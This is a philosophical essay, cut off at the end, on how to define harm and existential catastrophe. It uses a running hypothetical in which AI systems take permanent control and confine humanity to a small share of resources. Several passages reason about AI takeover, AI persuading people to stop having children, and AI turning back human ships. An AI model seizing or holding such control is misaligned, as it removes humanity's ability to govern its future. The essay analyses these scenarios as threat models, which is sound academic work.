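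If the unborn are not victims, is extinction any worse than the deaths it involves? Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. With 8 billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second 80 million more. On some views, extinction is bad only because of how it happens, so the second war is worse roughly in proportion to its extra deaths. Parfit thought the step from 99% to 100% was far bigger than the step from peace to 99%, because it also prevents all future generations from existing, a loss beyond the deaths themselves.

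These views disagree about a case in which AI systems use honest arguments to persuade everyone to have no children, and the last people live comfortably and die of old age. If extinction is bad only because of how it happens, nothing bad has happened, but if the lost future matters too, this is still a disaster, though a gentler one. Bostrom's calculation for people now alive also leaves out the loss of that future.

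Views of the first kind can still treat extinction as the worst possible catastrophe. Everyone would die, and people who knew the end was coming could not take comfort in thinking that their children or their work would outlast them. Some philosophers, such as David Benatar, think that a world without humans would be better, though Benatar still condemns killing people to bring it about.

The size of the further loss depends on what we count. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people could be born if humanity lasted another 10 million years with a stable population and 100-year lives. If each future life counts as much as a present one, the deaths of the 8 billion people alive today would be less than 0.002% of the total loss from extinction. Some people care more about the end of art, science and morality, or about projects that take many generations to finish.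 Most of these could continue in the confined future, so people who hold this view can call extinction a catastrophe and the confined future only a disappointment.

The table compares the accounts of harm with the total view, on which an outcome is better if it contains more well-being overall.

| Account or view | AI kills everyone | AI persuades everyone to have no children | People are born into the confined future | People are born into lives not worth living |
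|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Harm | No harm | No harm | No harm, if people who never exist have no well-being |
| Temporal | Doubtful, since the dead have no well-being | No harm | No harm | No harm to people who suffer from birth |
| Non-comparative | Harm, if death is a bad state | No harm | No harm, unless AI control is a bad state | Harm |
| Existence | Harm | No harm | Harm, if self-government is part of well-being | Harm |
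| Total view | Loss | Loss | Loss compared with the best feasible future, gain compared with stagnation | Loss |

### A loss to nobody in particular

Gardner distinguishes the value that well-being has for the person who enjoys it from any value it has apart from that. A situation in which five people all have headaches seems worse than one in which five different people exist and only one has a headache. But it isn't worse for anyone, since no one exists in both. If it is worse at all, it is worse impersonally. Harm, by contrast, is always harm for someone. Many philosophers who think a lost future is terrible therefore don't describe it as a harm, because they would have to identify who is harmed.

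Harman takes a middle position. She thinks we have some reason to create happy people because of the benefits to them, but that this reason is much weaker than our reasons against harming. A couple who decide not to have a happy child fail to do something good, but do nothing bad. On this view, letting humanity die out would deny benefits to trillions of people without harming them. She also thinks dying out would be a tragedy for us and for the last generation, and that avoiding it would justify having children even if some of their descendants were bound to suffer from radiation.

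Impersonal views also have problems. Ten billion people with a well-being of 100 each have a total of 1 trillion, while 2 trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at 1 each, have a total of 2 trillion. The total view therefore favours the second population, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Some philosophers combine impersonal reasons with reasons to avoid burdening particular people. That seems closer to what most of us believe, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that these philosophers have not explained in enough detail how to balance the two.

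If we reject the person-affecting view, whether the confined future is a catastrophe also depends on which view replaces it. Suppose the people whom the other 95% of resources could have supported would have had lives worth 60, the same as the people who do exist. On the total view, each missing life is a loss of 60. On a critical-level view that counts only well-being above, say, 20, each is a loss of 40. On the average view, which ranks outcomes by well-being per person, their absence is no loss.

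## How do definitions of existential catastrophe set the baseline?

After deciding which missing lives count, one must still decide how large a loss qualifies as an existential catastrophe and what baseline to measure it from. Researchers have proposed several definitions since 2002. Few state a baseline explicitly, but most imply one through a word such as "potential" or "expected".

### Measuring from what humanity could become

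Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose adverse outcome would wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted the outcomes into four classes. A bang is sudden extinction. In a crunch, human life continues but never reaches posthumanity, roughly a civilisation with abilities far beyond those of present humans. In a shriek, posthumanity arrives but is "an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable". In a whimper, it arrives and then gradually loses almost everything we value, or achieves only a tiny part of what it could have achieved.

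In every class except the bang, the baseline is explicitly what humanity could have become. People in a crunch might live as well as people do today. Bostrom's examples of a crunch include a world government that permanently stops technological progress and the technology turning out to be too hard to build. Stagnation, used earlier as a baseline for judging AI, counts here as a disaster.

Bostrom kept this baseline in 2013, when he reworded the second half of the definition as the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He also made permanent stagnation one of his main classes of existential risk. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes his description of "plateauing", in which progress levels off, perhaps somewhat above today's level but far below technological maturity. *Extinction of the human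 species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) still uses the 2013 wording.

The word "desirable" allows a very different baseline. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that many people now alive want to live to see a posthuman world. If "desirable" refers especially to them, even a smooth transition eighty years from now would be a major existential risk, because almost all of them would be dead by then. He didn't settle whether it does, but his later models of when to launch superintelligence make a similar assumption.

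*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) describes the loss of potential as getting locked into a bad set of futures: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form. In a talk about the book, Ord says humanity would lose everything it has and also "everything we could have ever achieved". He accepts that even locking in the current state of civilisation would be an existential catastrophe if our potential greatly exceeds it. Convergence Analysis quotes his analogy with parents who choose not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer straight away, but the choice may have ruined their future.

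The analogy is persuasive because we know from other children what an education would have given this one, but we have no other civilisations to tell us what ours would be missing. Ord also deliberately leaves open how the set of possible futures determines our potential. He says only that in any existential catastrophe most of that potential is gone and very little remains. The confined future probably qualifies, since it is worth 5 out of a possible 100.

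The definition also counts it as an existential catastrophe if civilisation lives happily on Earth until the sun dies. Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, objects that nobody alive in such a world would recognise a catastrophe. Arepo adds that humanity could bring this "catastrophe" about simply by adopting a population ethic that doesn't add up well-being across everyone who ever lives. Arepo favours adding it up, but thinks the definition shouldn't assume that view.

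### Measuring from what we could expect

*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) had already proposed a different baseline. It describes a totalitarian regime that takes control of the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escaping. If we don't call this an existential catastrophe, we exclude exactly the kind of event that people who worry about existential risk want to prevent. But if we do and humanity later escapes, the loss of potential was not permanent.

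They conclude that potential is a matter of degree, and define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. "Value" means whatever we care about, so people with different theories of population can all use the definition. The regime's arrival is a catastrophe on this definition even if humanity later escapes by luck. If the hope of escape later disappears, that is a second catastrophe.

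When losses are measured as fractions of the remaining expected value, a small loss can oddly count as an existential catastrophe while a larger one may not. Suppose the regime's arrival cuts the expected value of the future from 8 to 0.08, and the end of hope then cuts it from 0.08 to 0. Both are existential catastrophes because each destroys all or nearly all the value that was left, although the end of hope destroys only about a hundredth as much as the regime's arrival. The confined future falls short of the expected 8 by 3, a far larger loss than 0.08, but it may not count because it is only three-eighths of the expected value.

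### Greaves's inequality

Cotton-Barratt and Ord do not specify how large a fraction of expected value must be lost, or exactly what it means for an event to "cause" the loss. Greaves examines both questions. Her benchmark is the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth, rather than of the human species in particular. If AI systems replaced humans and then created large numbers of beings with very good lives, this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, even if the AI systems were not conscious. This exception does not apply to the confined future, where the AI systems make nothing of value.

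She defines the value of humanity's future as what would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. She assumes that this loss would be large, which follows naturally from the total view but much less clearly from person-affecting views. Anyone who thinks early extinction would not be very bad needs another benchmark.

One option is to judge events by how things actually turn out. An existential catastrophe is then an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Whether the confined future counts as a catastrophe depends on the future it replaced, so this definition has the same problems as the counterfactual account of harm.

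This definition can also count very ordinary acts as existential catastrophes. Helping someone across the road slightly changes who will be born, and through a long chain of accidents it might lead to a permanent dictatorship a century later. If it did, helping would have been an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little strange but not clearly wrong, since it gives nobody a reason to stop helping. As far as we can tell, refusing to help is just as likely to lead to dictatorship.

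Counting only losses that are part of the event itself, as drownings are part of a tsunami, would exclude such cases, but it would also exclude extinction, because most of the loss from extinction comes in the centuries and millennia afterwards. Requiring the loss to be reasonably predictable works better, but then we may as well use expected value.

The definition in terms of expected value compares three numbers. E is the expected value of the future on the evidence we have now, E(C) is its expected value if event C happens, and E(X) is its expected value if humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. C is an existential catastrophe if and only if

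E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X)),

where α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests that α might be 90% but that 50% would also be reasonable. Her preferred definition adds that the loss must be permanent. This excludes an imaginary sadist who creates and tortures an astronomical number of people this century, after which life returns to normal.

In the running example, E is 8 and E(X) is 0. The confined future is worth 5, so it lowers expected value by 3. With α at 50%, an event must lower expected value by more than 4 to count as an existential catastrophe. The confined future therefore does not count, although 95% of the value of the best feasible future is lost. The table applies the same test to other events.

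| Event | Expected value afterwards | Share of the expected 8 lost | Catastrophe if α = 50%? | Catastrophe if α = 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 100% | Yes | Yes |
| A permanent end to AI development | 0.1 | 98.75% | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems take control, and nobody knows yet whether people will survive | 3.8 | 52% | Yes | No |
| The confined future | 5 | 37.5% | No | No |

The row for AI systems taking control assumes that extinction in the example would happen only through a takeover. At the moment of takeover, only extinction and the confined future remain possible, with odds of 20 to 64, and expected value drops to 3.2/0.84, or 3.8. So the takeover can be an existential catastrophe even though the confined future, described in full, isn't one. Someone who wants to call the confined future a catastrophe at α = 50% might do better to call the takeover the catastrophe instead.

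A permanent end to AI development comes out almost as bad as extinction, and much worse than the confined future. This result depends heavily on giving stagnation a value of 0.1, which assumes that value is proportional to resources. If stagnation were worth 6, ending AI development would lose only a quarter of the expected value.

The test also responds perversely to progress in safety, which can turn the same future into a catastrophe. The confined future counts as a catastrophe only if expected value beforehand was above 5/(1 − α), which is 10 if α is 50% and 50 if α is 90%. Suppose safety research eliminated the 20% risk of extinction and the other outcomes became more likely in proportion. Expected value would rise to exactly 10, and if α is 50%, any further improvement would make the confined future a catastrophe.

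### The discovery and the disaster

There is more than one way to work out E(C), the expected value of the future "if C happens". We can't measure it by how people's expectations change after C, because if C is extinction, nobody is left to have expectations.

Greaves illustrates the choice with a case she calls Secret lock-in. A dictatorship takes over the world and makes life grim for most people. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. In fact, powerful AI has made the regime permanent, but only its inner circle knows. The public later finds out. Intuitively, the catastrophe happened when the dictatorship took over, and the discovery is only bad news about it.

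One way to calculate E(C) is conditioning, which asks what people should believe once they learn that C has happened. This can give the wrong result, as an example shows. Suppose a permanent dictatorship is worth 0, a future after its overthrow is worth 20, and the public had given permanence a 10% chance. Before the public discovers that the regime is permanent, expected value is 18 (90% of 20). After the discovery, people should be certain that it is permanent, so expected value is 0, and the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe.

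The other way is counterfactual imaging, which evaluates C by what it would bring about. It moves the probability of each possible world in which the public doesn't make the discovery to the worlds that would have resulted if the public had made it, without changing the earlier history. Finding evidence of permanence doesn't make a regime permanent, so a world with a fragile regime becomes a world with a fragile regime and misleading evidence. The chance of permanence stays at 10% and expected value at 18, so the discovery is not a catastrophe.

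Newcomb's problem illustrates this distinction. Taking only one of the two boxes is good evidence that it contains a million dollars, but doesn't cause the money to be there. Greaves prefers imaging, though she thinks conditioning would cause few problems in practice. If an audit might reveal that AI systems already had permanent control, that finding could count as an "existential catastrophe" under conditioning. But blocking the audit to prevent that finding would also remove the chance of a reassuring one.

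### Chances before and after

Greaves also considers a version that uses objective chances instead of evidence, on which an existential catastrophe occurs between two times if expected value, calculated from the chances at each time, falls by more than a fraction α of the expected value that extinction would have removed at the earlier time. This version handles Secret lock-in easily, because the chance of recovery drops when the regime becomes permanent, whether or not anyone knows, and the discovery doesn't lower it any further.

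It is hard to specify which chances we mean. If the laws of physics are deterministic, the actual future has a physical chance of 1 at all times, so no event ever changes the expected value. We need everyday chances, such as a tossed coin's even chance of landing heads, or the chance of nuclear war that President Kennedy put at "somewhere between one out of three and even" during the Cuban missile crisis. But biology, psychology and the social sciences describe the world at different levels and may give different chances. Greaves thinks this complicates the definition unhelpfully, and on balance prefers to base expected value on evidence instead.

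Comparing chances at two times also uses a temporal baseline, like the temporal account of harm, but it tracks humanity's prospects rather than a person's well-being. It handles a predictable decline better, because the earlier expected value already includes that decline, so we don't blame the latest event for all of it. But like the temporal account, it can miss a slow decline, because the verdict still depends on which two times we choose.

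The comparison also combines everything that happens in the interval. Suppose an AI takeover lowers expected value by 60%, and an unrelated breakthrough in the same year doubles what remains. Expected value falls by only 20% over the year, which hides the takeover's effect unless we choose a shorter interval. Imaging avoids this problem because it tests one event at a time.

### What could "potential" mean?

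Most definitions still refer to lost potential, so it matters whether potential is a separate baseline. Greaves argues that the word is either misleading or another name for expected value.

Greaves gives a counterexample to the natural reading of humanity's potential as the value of the best future that remains possible. She imagines a global dictatorship that people have only about a 1% chance of overthrowing before humans die out. Its arrival would surely be an existential catastrophe, even though the best future would remain possible. If overthrowing the regime would restore the original odds in the running example, and life under it is worth nothing, expected value falls from 8 to 0.08 while the value of the best possible future stays at 100. Greaves adds that, strictly speaking, even extinction may not make a good future impossible, because a quantum fluctuation could in principle put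 every atom back in place.

Defining the best feasible future as the 99.99th percentile solves the problem of quantum fluctuations but not that of the dictatorship. The original chance of reaching the best feasible future was 2%. Under a dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown, that chance falls to 0.02%, which is still above 0.01%, so the 99.99th percentile stays at 100. If the chance of overthrow were 0.4%, the chance of reaching that future would be 0.008%, and the 99.99th percentile would fall to 20. It is hard to believe that such a small difference could determine whether a dictatorship destroys humanity's potential.

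This is a strong argument against using the best possible future to judge events whose consequences are uncertain, but a weaker one against using it to judge a settled outcome. The AI systems' control in the confined future is permanent by definition, so there is not even a small chance of escaping it and reaching the best future.

On another reading, which Ord has considered, our potential is how well we could expect things to go if humanity followed the best possible course of action. Greaves objects that many existential catastrophes are catastrophes because we don't expect humanity to follow that course. If we assume ideal conduct, we have to assume that a dictator would step down, so a permanent dictatorship would hardly reduce our potential.

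Her objection works less well for AI. If AI systems have taken permanent control, ideal conduct by humans could no longer recover the other 95% of resources. Suppose ideal conduct before the takeover would have led to an expected value of 60. Then the confined future, worth 5, destroys 92% of humanity's potential in this sense and counts as a catastrophe even at α = 90%. This reading also matches Convergence Analysis's distinction between destroying humanity's potential and keeping it but never using it well. It can't replace expected value, though, because it still doesn't count the dictatorships as catastrophes.

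The remaining reading, which Greaves recommends, equates potential with expected value. She thinks the definition would then be less confusing if it said "expected value" instead of "potential".

### When nothing happens

Stagnation may no longer count as an existential catastrophe if the definition refers to lost expected value instead of lost potential. Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that Bostrom's definition compares us with "the most optimistic potential we could reach", so merely failing to reach a much better future is a catastrophe. They find it more natural to use the word for events than for things that never happen. If life could have arisen on a planet but didn't, it seems odd to say that a catastrophe lasted there for billions of years.

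They propose the term "existential eucatastrophe" for an event that greatly increases expected value, borrowing Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. The origin of life on Earth was probably one. Greaves specifies that the increase must be at least comparable to the whole existing expected value. If people overthrow the dictatorship against odds of 99 to 1, we can say that a eucatastrophe followed a catastrophe. That explains why avoiding the regime was worth almost any sacrifice, even though it did not last.

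In this vocabulary, a first self-sufficient settlement on another planet could be a eucatastrophe, while never settling space might not count as an event, and so not as a catastrophe. A world in which nobody ever gets round to building advanced AI also contains no event that we could call the catastrophe. A permanent global ban would be an event, and could be a catastrophe if it made a valuable future much less likely. The distinction is natural, but it makes the verdict depend on how stagnation comes about, even though people miss the same future whether AI is banned or nobody thinks of building it.

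Greaves shows that when a good outcome and a much worse one are both still possible, securing the good one is a eucatastrophe and losing it is a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the world builds advanced AI, making the future worth 8 on average, and a 50% chance that it never does, making the future worth 0.1. The expected value is 4.05. Committing to build it would raise that by 3.95 and a permanent ban would lower it by 3.95, a change of about 98% either way. Reducing existential risk is then the same as increasing the chance of a eucatastrophe.

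The symmetry disappears when one outcome is nearly certain. If the world is 99% likely to build AI, expected value is 7.92. Going ahead adds 1% to it, while a ban removes 99%. If the world is only 1% likely to build AI, expected value is 0.18. Going ahead then multiplies it by almost 45, while a ban removes 44%, which is not enough for a catastrophe at α = 50%. Whether a ban would be a catastrophe therefore depends on how likely AI development was to continue without it, even if the ban leads to the same stagnation in every case.

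### Whose expectations, and how large a fraction?

Greaves considers the vagueness of α a virtue because the idea of an existential catastrophe is itself vague. But if the threshold is arbitrary, losses just short of it deserve almost as much attention as losses just beyond it. Forethought asks why we should care only about "drastic" losses once we count catastrophes that leave humans alive. Convergence Analysis would reserve the term "existential catastrophe" for losing the vast majority of our potential and call smaller permanent losses "non-existential trajectory changes", which can still be important. The confined future's loss of 37.5% of expected value would fall into this second category, as would far smaller losses.

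The choice of evidence matters even more. Greaves uses the probabilities that the evidence supports, regardless of what people believe, so unsupported pessimism can't stop an event from counting as a catastrophe. But people have different evidence. An engineer who has seen a laboratory's unpublished safety tests may reasonably expect less of the future than the public does. The same takeover could then be an existential catastrophe relative to the public's evidence but not relative to the engineer's.

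Evidence also changes over time. Nadia, who was born into the confined future, already knows that the takeover happened, so on her evidence the expected value is already 5 and the takeover doesn't lower it. Greaves calls this the problem of old catastrophes and suggests using the evidence available before the takeover to decide whether it was a catastrophe. This seems right, but it means that Nadia has to judge her world by the expectations of people who died before she was born.

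Those people may not have expected much from the future. Arepo notes that, on some assumptions, the risk of early extinction is already high enough to make the expected value of the future low. Suppose the evidence before the takeover supported a 95% chance of extinction, a 5% chance of the confined future, and a negligible chance of anything better. The expected value was then about 0.25, and the confined future is worth twenty times as much, so it would be an existential eucatastrophe by Greaves's definition.

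It would still be a 95% loss measured against the best feasible future, as long as that future had still had at least a one in ten thousand chance of happening. This baseline is much less sensitive to pessimism, but it counts far more futures as catastrophes, since Forethought argues that only a narrow range of them come close to the best.

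## Is a good future that falls far short of the best one a catastrophe?

Nearly every future may be a large loss compared with the best feasible one, including many that the people living in them would love. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue this in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*. They call a future "mostly great" if it is worth at least half as much as the best feasible one (50 on the running example's scale), and ask how many futures would reach that mark if nobody made a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best one.

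### One flaw can be enough

In an imagined future called common-sense utopia, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Wars have stopped, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. It is hard to see what could be badly wrong with such a world.

A rich and contented future could have flaws that are hard to see from the inside, as past societies did. Since agriculture began, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or cruel punishments, and often even the victims didn't see that these things were wrong. In the future, people might own conscious digital beings as they own software today, or give them the vote and soon be outvoted. They might fill space with machines that feel bliss and do nothing else. That would waste nearly all of the future's potential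 value if friendship and knowledge matter in themselves, but if only pleasure matters, so would refusing to build the machines.

How much one such mistake lowers a future's value depends on whether value behaves like a sum or a product. Suppose we score a future from 0 to 1 on each of happiness, freedom, diversity, fairness and use of the available resources. Scored generously, the confined future might get 1 on everything except resources, where it gets 0.05. The average of its scores is 0.81, which seems close to ideal. Their product is 0.05, which matches its value of 5 out of 100 in the running example.

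Forethought's toy model multiplies several such scores, each independent of the others and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five scores, the average future comes to 1/2⁵, or about 0.03, and the 99.99th percentile is about 0.64. The average future is therefore about 5% as good as the best feasible one, just like the confined future, and only about 0.6% of futures are mostly great. (The essay puts the best feasible future at 0.48, but that is the 99.9th percentile.)

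Much of this result comes from assuming that the scores are independent. A society wise enough to treat digital beings well is probably more likely to get other things right. If the five scores were always identical, the average future would be 17% as good as the best feasible one, and 13% of futures would be mostly great, about twenty times as many as when the scores are independent. People can also hit a narrow target if they aim for it. As Moorhouse and MacAskill point out, very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them.

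### Which moral views are hard to please?

Forethought calls a moral view "fussy" if it counts few possible futures as close to the best, and "easygoing" if it counts many. The total view is fussy because it makes value proportional to the resources that people use well. Forethought estimates that 20 billion galaxies are within reach, five times the figure in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*. On that estimate, a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value.

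Even a future that fills every galaxy might fall far short of the best one, because the best uses of resources may be far better than good ones. Forethought cites a survey in which over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The survey is weak evidence about value, but the claim about resources is plausible, because future people could use a galaxy in so many ways that it would be surprising if a large share of them were nearly as good as the best.

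We could try to avoid fussiness by putting an upper limit on value, so that beyond some point more happy people add almost nothing. But this changes little if the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, because the universe is probably so large, and contains so many other civilisations, that humanity's contribution is tiny. Over such a small range, each extra galaxy adds about as much as the one before.

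If the limit applies only to what humanity adds, and is fairly low, a small share of the galaxies could be nearly as good as all of them. But this also depends on how we count suffering. Suppose we total the good and the bad separately, with the same kind of limit on each, and one happy star system gets us halfway to the limit. Then one miserable star system cancels half of everything good, even if it is the only one among the 10²² stars within reach. Alternatively, we could subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit. That view is easygoing, but it strangely implies that if a million galaxies of misery exactly cancel out the happy galaxies, adding a single happy star system turns a worthless future into a mostly great one.

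| How value works | Approximate value of the confined future |
|---|---|
| Proportional to resources used well | 5 |
| Upper limit on the value of the whole universe | 5 |
| Low limit on what humanity adds, with good and bad totalled separately | Near 100 if nobody suffers, 50 or less if there is a star system's worth of suffering |
| Low limit on what humanity adds, with the bad subtracted first | Near 100, unless suffering almost outweighs the good |

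Forethought thinks the easygoing views are implausible. Some may favour human extinction, because a small chance of a horrific future can outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one. But the total view favours gambles that common sense rejects, in which extinction is almost certain, so these strange cases do not clearly support fussiness.

Someone unsure which view is right could average across them. Suppose they put one-third of their confidence in the total view, on which the confined future is worth 5, and two-thirds in easygoing views, on which it is worth 99. The average is 68, so the confined future is mostly great. This assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on every view.

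Forethought gives a good reason to reject that assumption. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe within reach was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone who fixed the gap this way would have had to cut the total view's weight in everyday choices to less than a billionth of what it was, only because of this discovery. If we instead suppose the total view has a hundred times as much at stake as the others, the confined future's average drops to 7. Averaging therefore replaces the disagreement between the views with a disagreement about how to compare their stakes.

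### Robin's golf clubs

Even if the confined future is worth only 5 out of 100, it may not have harmed anyone. Robin does not seem harmed by missing out on Batman's golf clubs either, but the counterfactual account implies that he is. Philosophers call this the omission problem, or the failure to benefit problem.

Hanna (2015), in *Harm: Omission, Preemption, Freedom*, accepts that Batman harms Robin, but only a little, by keeping the clubs he had meant to give him. In Ben Bradley's original version of the case, the Joker talks Batman into keeping them. Hanna thinks the Joker harms Robin by stopping the gift. The Joker does this only by changing Batman's mind, and Batman's change of mind has the same effect on Robin, so it harms him too. Hanna suspects we resist this conclusion because we tend to call acts harmful only when we disapprove of them. If Batman had intended to give Robin a fortune,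 the harm would be much larger, but Batman still wouldn't have had a strong duty to give it to him.

This does not make every missing benefit a harm. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it. Without that decision, he might have forgotten the idea, and Robin would still have no Batmobile. Klocksiem proposed a similar test in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*. We tend to see a harm when something had to stop a better outcome that was on its way, and a mere failure to benefit when something would have had to bring that outcome about.

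In the running example, the best feasible future had only a 2% chance, against 14% for the future worth 20. If we assume, as before, that extinction would come only through an AI takeover, these are the only two possibilities without a takeover, and the future worth 20 is seven times as likely. The natural comparison is therefore with that future, which makes the confined future a shortfall of 15, rather than the 95 we get by comparing it with the best feasible future. Only part of that 15 is a loss to anyone in particular.

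Klocksiem later suggested that Robin does suffer a harm but that Batman does not *do* him any harm, because Batman's part is passive and he breaks no obligation. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Doing Harm*, reply that anyone who does something that is a harm to Robin harms him, just as anyone who performs a kick kicks.

They also ask what the harm to Robin could consist of, since he feels no pain. Klocksiem seems to need "negative events", such as Robin's not being as happy as the clubs would have made him. If such events exist, people are harmed whenever they miss a benefit, and even someone who receives $50 is harmed by not receiving $1,000. Defining harm by the best feasible future causes the same problem. If failing to reach that future is an event that harms us, then almost anything that could happen to humanity would harm us.

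Their last case resembles the confined future. Batman has two sets of clubs and gives Robin the very good set, but would otherwise have given him an even better one. The gift makes Robin much happier. On Klocksiem's later view, Batman harms Robin because he actively makes him the owner of the lesser clubs, but would have done no harm by keeping both sets. Carlson and colleagues call this absurd, and it would be just as odd to say that AI systems harm people by giving them 5% of the galaxies but would not have harmed them by giving them none.

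### A gift, or something owed?

Batman may keep the clubs because he owns them, but AI systems do not own the galaxies. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes the galaxies as humanity's for the taking. Even if there are many alien civilisations, at least some of the reachable universe is open to us, and we would have created the rival that would take it from us.

Unowned land may be a better comparison than golf clubs, though, because being first in line is not ownership. John Locke thought people could claim such land if they left "enough, and as good" for others. About 200 million galaxies are surely enough for everyone now alive, and presumably as good as the rest. They are not enough for all the people who could have lived in the other galaxies, but those people will never exist, so they will have no complaint. Locke also thought nobody should take more than they could use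 before it spoiled, but in the confined future the AI systems make nothing of value with their 95%.

The AI systems would also have to do more than withhold help. If people in the confined future built a ship and set out for a closed galaxy, the systems would have to turn them back. Those on board would have been better off without the interference, so by Klocksiem's earlier test it harms them rather than merely failing to benefit them. People who never wanted to leave are not harmed in this way.

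The developers' position differs from both Batman's and the AI systems'. Klocksiem's later view also counts people as doing harm if they failed in an obligation to prevent it. Developers never owned the galaxies, so they had no right to hand them over permanently. If they owed it to everyone else not to do so without asking, the loss looks much less like merely not receiving a gift.

### Does a missed benefit count for less?

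Many people think that, other things equal, our reasons not to harm are stronger than our reasons to benefit. Unruh's *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations* (2020) defends the related principle that the reason against doing harm is stronger than the reason against merely allowing it. Bradley's *Asymmetries in Benefiting, Harming and Creating* (2012) argues that a general asymmetry between harming and benefiting is hard to defend. Hanna suggests that we may overestimate the importance of harm because we think first of the worst cases.

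If the asymmetry is real, its size determines how much it favours the confined future. On the running example's scale, a guaranteed confined future is as good as a gamble with a 5% chance of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. That changes if the 5 points lost through extinction are a harm and the 95 points gained through success are a benefit, and harms count for more. If harms count twice as much as benefits, the gamble needs an almost 10% chance of success to be as good as the confined future. If they count ten times as much, it needs a 34% chance, and if they count a hundred times as much, 84%.

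Even a tenfold asymmetry, which is already large, would give the missing 95 points a weight of 9.5, nearly twice the 5 at stake in extinction. To make the shortfall negligible, we would need a further reason to discount it. One possible reason is that most of the benefits would have gone to people who will never exist. Someone who thinks we have little or no reason to create happy people can ignore most of the 95 points, whatever they think about harm.

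The asymmetry is also about what we should do, whereas Forethought's claim is about which outcomes are better. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that we might hope a gamble happens and still think it wrong to choose it, for example because it imposes a terrible risk on other people. So the best feasible future could be the right standard for measuring how much the world has lost without being the right standard for deciding whether a developer has harmed anyone.

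### Is it doom?

People who worry about AI often state their "P(doom)", the probability they give to a disastrous outcome, but it is unclear which outcomes count as disastrous. Some argue that leaving humanity only the Solar System would satisfy Bostrom's definition of existential risk. Others object that this would only be a failure to improve, because when we call a war "existential" for a country, we mean that it could destroy the country, not that it could limit its growth. The usual reply is that Bostrom wanted a term for every outcome in which humanity loses most of its potential, and that "extinction" already covers the narrower idea.

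The objection to the word is fair, but it doesn't show that the loss is small. In *Taboo P(doom)*, Nathan Barnard points out that "doom" can mean either that everyone dies or that humanity misses 99.99% of the future's value while everyone lives a very good life. Barnard thinks the second is comparable to the first mainly on total utilitarian views, and that preventing each may require different measures. *Varieties of Doom* likewise describes doom as a distribution of outcomes, some milder than death and some worse, which people tend to respond to with the fear of death.

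In a small online poll, people interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible) chose the mildest scenario they would still call doom. In one scenario, AI takes control without bloodshed and gently keeps people from settling space, while human welfare rises rapidly. About 80% of the 21 respondents did not count this disempowerment as doom, although the person who ran the poll did. With so few volunteers, the exact figure means little. Still, it is striking that most respondents reserved "doom" for something worse, because concern for the distant future is unusually common in this movement.

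Another proposal uses an absolute threshold instead of a fraction of potential. It takes the happiest billion human lives of 2024 as one unit and treats any future worth 1,000 units or less as extremely bad compared with what was possible. Common-sense utopia would pass this threshold in about ten generations if its hundred billion people were equally happy. Sagan's 500 trillion future people would also pass it, even if each of their lives were worth only a hundredth as much. By this standard neither the confined future nor a long stagnation is a catastrophe, because only the amount of good counts, however much more was possible.

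### What if the AI systems' lives matter?

The running example assumes that the AI systems make nothing of value. A commenter on *Taboo P(doom)* distinguishes dumb machines that replace humanity from conscious machines that spread a rich culture through the universe. The commenter compares the second outcome to humans replacing earlier primates and thinks it is "maybe not so bad". Barnard agrees only if the machines are conscious and living good lives.

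People disagree somewhat about how likely this is. If an AI spares the Solar System for people, that shows very little about what it would do with billions of galaxies, because sparing one star takes almost none of its resources. Some people still infer that it would do broadly good things elsewhere, since it must care about something besides paperclips. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* says that AI could succeed humanity without this being doom, but that such an outcome would probably be extremely hard to achieve.

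Suppose the AI systems use their 95% of resources with efficiency *v*, where 1 means as well as anyone could and 0 means that they create nothing of value. The confined future is then worth 5 + 95*v*, and it is mostly great if *v* is at least 47%. The expected-value baseline also rises with *v*, because the confined future has a 64% chance of happening. If the other outcomes keep their values, the confined future beats that baseline once *v* exceeds about 9%. Even 9% may be hard to reach if Forethought is right that the best uses of resources are far better than almost all others.

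Not everyone would accept the formula. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* counts alien AI systems as part of humanity's future only if humanity, on reflection, endorses them as a good part of it. Someone who thinks human values have special importance might give even the happiest AI civilisation a *v* close to zero. *v* can also be negative, for example if the AI systems run vast numbers of digital minds that suffer. An efficiency of about −5% is enough to make the confined future as bad as extinction, however well its human inhabitants live.

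## Which baselines do AI harm formulas, laws and company rules use?

Engineers who want an AI system to avoid harm need a definition of harm that a computer can calculate, and legislators need one that a court can apply. Both have to adopt a baseline, even if they never use the word.

### A default action or a default utility

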